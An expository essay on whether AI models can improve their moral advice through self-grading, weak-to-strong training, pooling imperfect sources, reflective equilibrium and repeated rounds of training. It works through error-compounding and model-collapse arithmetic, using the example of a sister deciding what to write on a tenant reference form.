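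Checking an answer to a moral question is probably easier than writing one in some respects but not in others. It's easier to check whether a reply to the sister considers the landlord than to think of him unprompted. But judging whether a reply gives too much weight to her brother's housing takes the same moral judgment as writing it, so a model with the wrong view would tend to approve its own mistake.

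Zhu and Lazar have the best evidence for a gap of the first kind, since models' checklists covered far more of the philosophers' criteria than their ordinary answers did. The difference was largest for small models such as LLaMA 3.1 8B, whose checklists covered 86 percent of the criteria while its answers covered 54 percent. In a sample of 100 cases, points found only in the models' checklists outnumbered points found only in the human lists by more than two to one, though about 45 percent of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing. Zhu and Lazar accept that checklists can't yet test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations. A more direct test would have a model grade its own advice, then ask people who can't see the grades which advice is better.

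The evidence on self-grading is mixed. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 produced much better training data when it revised its advice, but it could refer to the constitution. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a small Gemma model flagged its own replies for accepting the user's framing, and the larger judge agreed with nearly all of those flags. The small model's errors were therefore mainly failures to flag replies that it should have flagged.

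### Pooling sources with different mistakes

A model can outperform every source it learns from if the sources make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the moves of human games on the chess website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1300, yet both played at a rating of around 1500.

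Imitation alone can't achieve this. A perfect imitator of k players chooses each move with their average probability,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. The improvement came from lowering the temperature until the model nearly always chose its most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a weak player might blunder but most players wouldn't.

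A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in those players' moves. They also emphasize that their models removed errors and showed no sign of new abstract reasoning.

Whether a student can outperform its advisers depends on the kind of errors they make. Suppose three people advise on housing, medicine and work, and each question has two possible answers. Each adviser is always right in a different field and guesses in the other two, so each is right two-thirds of the time overall. Averaged across the advisers, the right answer to every question has a probability of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 67 percent, so a student that picks the more probable answer is always right. Now suppose that advisers share a misconception about each field outside their own and choose the wrong answer there 90 percent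 of the time. The right answer's average probability drops to 40 percent, so the student is always wrong, even though each adviser is right 40 percent of the time.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both situations with simulated experts writing about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts but made independent mistakes, a GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. When experts share misconceptions, their errors no longer cancel out, but a model trained on their writing can still surpass them if the experts write mostly about what they know, because correct statements then outnumber the misconceptions. This may not hold for moral writing. People who have let out a flat may write more about tenant references, but the people who write most about a moral dispute could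 also be the most partisan.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed four kinds of task, including forecasting and detecting hidden malicious behavior. Discussion worked better than combining their separate answers, and the individual models' judgments improved too. This result is more favorable than those of most of the earlier experiments, perhaps because the models came from different companies. However, all four tasks had an outside standard for judging answers, so the experiment doesn't show that discussing moral questions would have the same benefit.

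### Learning the rule behind imperfect labels

A student may also do better than its labels by learning a general rule. Suppose M0 gives bad advice in 100 of 1,000 cases about deceiving third parties. If those 100 cases have nothing else in common, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is not to deceive third parties, and the student may apply it even where M0 didn't. But if all 100 involve a user protecting a relative, the student can easily learn an exception for relatives.

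Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from weak ones. They measured the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is one half. On 22 language tasks, including some about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the labels, raised this to nearly 80 percent.

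Students did much worse at predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, the closest of these tasks to giving good advice, and usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. They also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had learned some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, but longer training could make students copy more.

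Most comparisons in this work give the student an advantage that M1 lacks when it starts from M0's weights. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes that advantage in a simple mathematical setting. The student has the same form as its teacher but is trained on a limited number of labels, so it can't reproduce the teacher exactly.

Theory also suggests when departing from the teacher helps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on the inequality

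student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε)

A student's disagreement with its teacher guarantees an improvement only when it exceeds the remainder ε, which a developer can't work out from the disagreement itself. If a student tells the sister to be honest when its teacher didn't, the developer can't tell from the formula whether that is an improvement.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out its teacher's noise, but that the teacher's blind spots limit what the student can learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that a student inherits the errors it can represent, so the most accurate teacher may not be the best for a given student. A strong language model can represent a preference for relatives over strangers, so it would probably inherit that bias from its teacher.

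Training that reinforces a model's mistakes on one problem can still correct its answers to others. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six math problems where its rewards mostly favored wrong answers, and it began to solve two other problems that it had previously gotten wrong. Becoming more confident helped on those two problems because the model already leaned toward good answers to them. A developer would need a separate set of moral cases, with verdicts from outside the training loop, to see whether the same had happened in ethics.

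### Adding something from outside

Outside input can improve the student on questions where M0's own preferences are wrong, and documents are the easiest kind to add. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to reflect on whatever principles appear in the prompt, without human-written examples. On principles left out of training, the trained models won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons against ordinary system prompts, and 66.8 to 86.9 percent against prompts that explicitly asked for reflection. A student can therefore learn to reflect on principles in new documents, though someone still has to write good principles.

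He and colleagues also favor outside checkers, such as a program that runs code or verifies a proof, because these don't become less reliable as the model changes. In their early tests, the model kept improving with rewards based on verification, without the collapse that rewards for agreement eventually caused.

Moral advice has no such checker, but facts and objections can partly substitute for one. A landlord could explain what he uses the form for, a tenants' organization could say how often old arrears lead to rejection, and the brother could say whether he minds the landlord knowing. Any of these might change the advice. Someone would still have to judge the objections, since a landlord may overstate his own interests. Adding people's objections to the training data works only if the developer lets them overturn M0's verdict. If M0 is used to decide which objections count, its bias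 can exclude the ones that would best correct it.

### Whether reflection improves values

The optimistic case is that a model with decent values can improve them by reflecting, as people do. The philosophical method for this is reflective equilibrium. When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, a person can revise either one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. The sister might start with the principle that she should always keep her family's secrets. If she also thinks it would be wrong for another referee to deceive her, she could limit the principle to secrets she can keep without lying to someone who relies on her.

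A model with mostly good judgments might correct its bad ones in the same way, because the bad ones conflict with many of the good ones. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares repeated cycles of critique, revision and training to this process. It treats red teaming, in which people or programs search for bad behavior, as a test of whether the equilibrium holds up.

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a person can become consistent just by removing the conflicts among the views they started with. Someone who puts family before honesty in most cases can reach equilibrium by giving up the judgments that put honesty first. Defenders answer that wide reflective equilibrium also brings in background theories and arguments, which can challenge the starting views. This answer is reasonable for a person who reads opposing arguments and meets the people affected, but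 a model that reads only its own answers has far fewer chances to encounter such a challenge.

Simulations also suggest that reaching equilibrium doesn't show a view is correct. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that a formal version of the method increased agreement but didn't lead to a unique result, and he concludes that the method allows more than one justified view. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, guaranteed that each simulated person would reach equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on just a few equilibria. Two developers could likewise each train a model until it was stable and find that the models still disagreed about the sister's form.

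The comparison with people may also make the models look better than they are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate corrected people's judgments but not those of weaker models. The instructions matter, since GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54 to 61 percent under one system prompt. But in one test of open models, Gemma-3-4b's accuracy fell from 72 to 48 percent, and requiring the models to reach a consensus produced the lowest final accuracy of the four procedures compared.

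Training on a constitution is also more one-sided than reflective equilibrium, because it moves the model's answers toward the document, but the document changes only if someone revises it. A developer could make the process more like human reflection by collecting cases where the principles lead to advice that people reject and using them to revise the principles.

The debate over iterated amplification centers on a similar question. Supporters hope to proceed in small steps, with each model helping to supervise one that is only slightly stronger. When Burns and colleagues tried this with a series of model sizes, it helped substantially on chess puzzles, slightly on language tasks, and not at all on predicting which replies people prefer. Critics had already objected that Go has a winner, which corrects the program's errors, and that a system built from well-intentioned parts may not be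 well-intentioned itself. Supporters can reply that in Christiano's original design, a human combined the sub-answers in every round and could notice when the values were going wrong. This reply is weaker for later methods that leave out the human.

Suppose b is the size of a moral bias, and each round multiplies it by k:

b after T rounds = kᵀ · b at the start

Suppose each round of training multiplies a bias by k. If k is 0.5, a bias that affects 20 percent of verdicts affects 2.5 percent after three rounds. If k is 1.2, it affects 35 percent. The optimistic case requires k to be below 1, and the sceptical case requires it to be above 1. The two tests of moral self-training can't settle which is right, because one improved agreement with people, the other only made verdicts firmer, and neither continued through several generations of models.

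### How errors compound over rounds

Random errors can accumulate even without any bias. Suppose people split evenly on whether the sister may write "no", and a developer trains a first model on 100 of their verdicts. The share of "no" in that sample has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Each later model trains only on 100 verdicts from the one before, and every new sample adds its own error. If σ² is the variance of a single verdict and n the number of examples, the variance after T models is approximately

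T · σ² / n

After ten models the standard error is about 15 points. If the process continues, the models will eventually all answer "yes" or all answer "no", even without any voting and even though people are still evenly divided. Researchers call such degradation model collapse.

Keeping the old data slows this down. If each model trains on the original verdicts plus all the verdicts that earlier models produced, the t-th batch makes up only 1/t of the data, so its new error shifts the result by only 1/t as much. The variance becomes

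(σ² / n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times σ²/n. In the example, the standard error stays below 6.5 points however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies this pattern across a wider class of statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that models avoided collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data.

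*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it finds that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Keeping the original data can stop errors from growing without limit but still leave the model worse than one trained only on real data. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers use "model collapse" in conflicting ways, stresses the difference between replacing the original data with synthetic data and adding synthetic data to it.

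Systematic errors are harder to dilute. If half the training verdicts come from people and half from a model that excuses lying 20 points too often, the average is 10 points too lenient, and a larger dataset with the same mix doesn't change that. Rewarding agreement can make such a bias grow. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* attributes this growth to shared changes, which every question reinforces at once. Learning that generalizes well across questions can offset this, so adding data doesn't always make collapse more likely.

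Which original data the developer keeps also matters for moral training. Keeping M0's verdicts limits how far later models drift from M0 but preserves its mistakes. Verdicts and reasons from people can help correct those mistakes if the people don't make them too. A developer who adds new cases in each round, judged by people outside the training loop, can also measure whether the bias is shrinking or growing.
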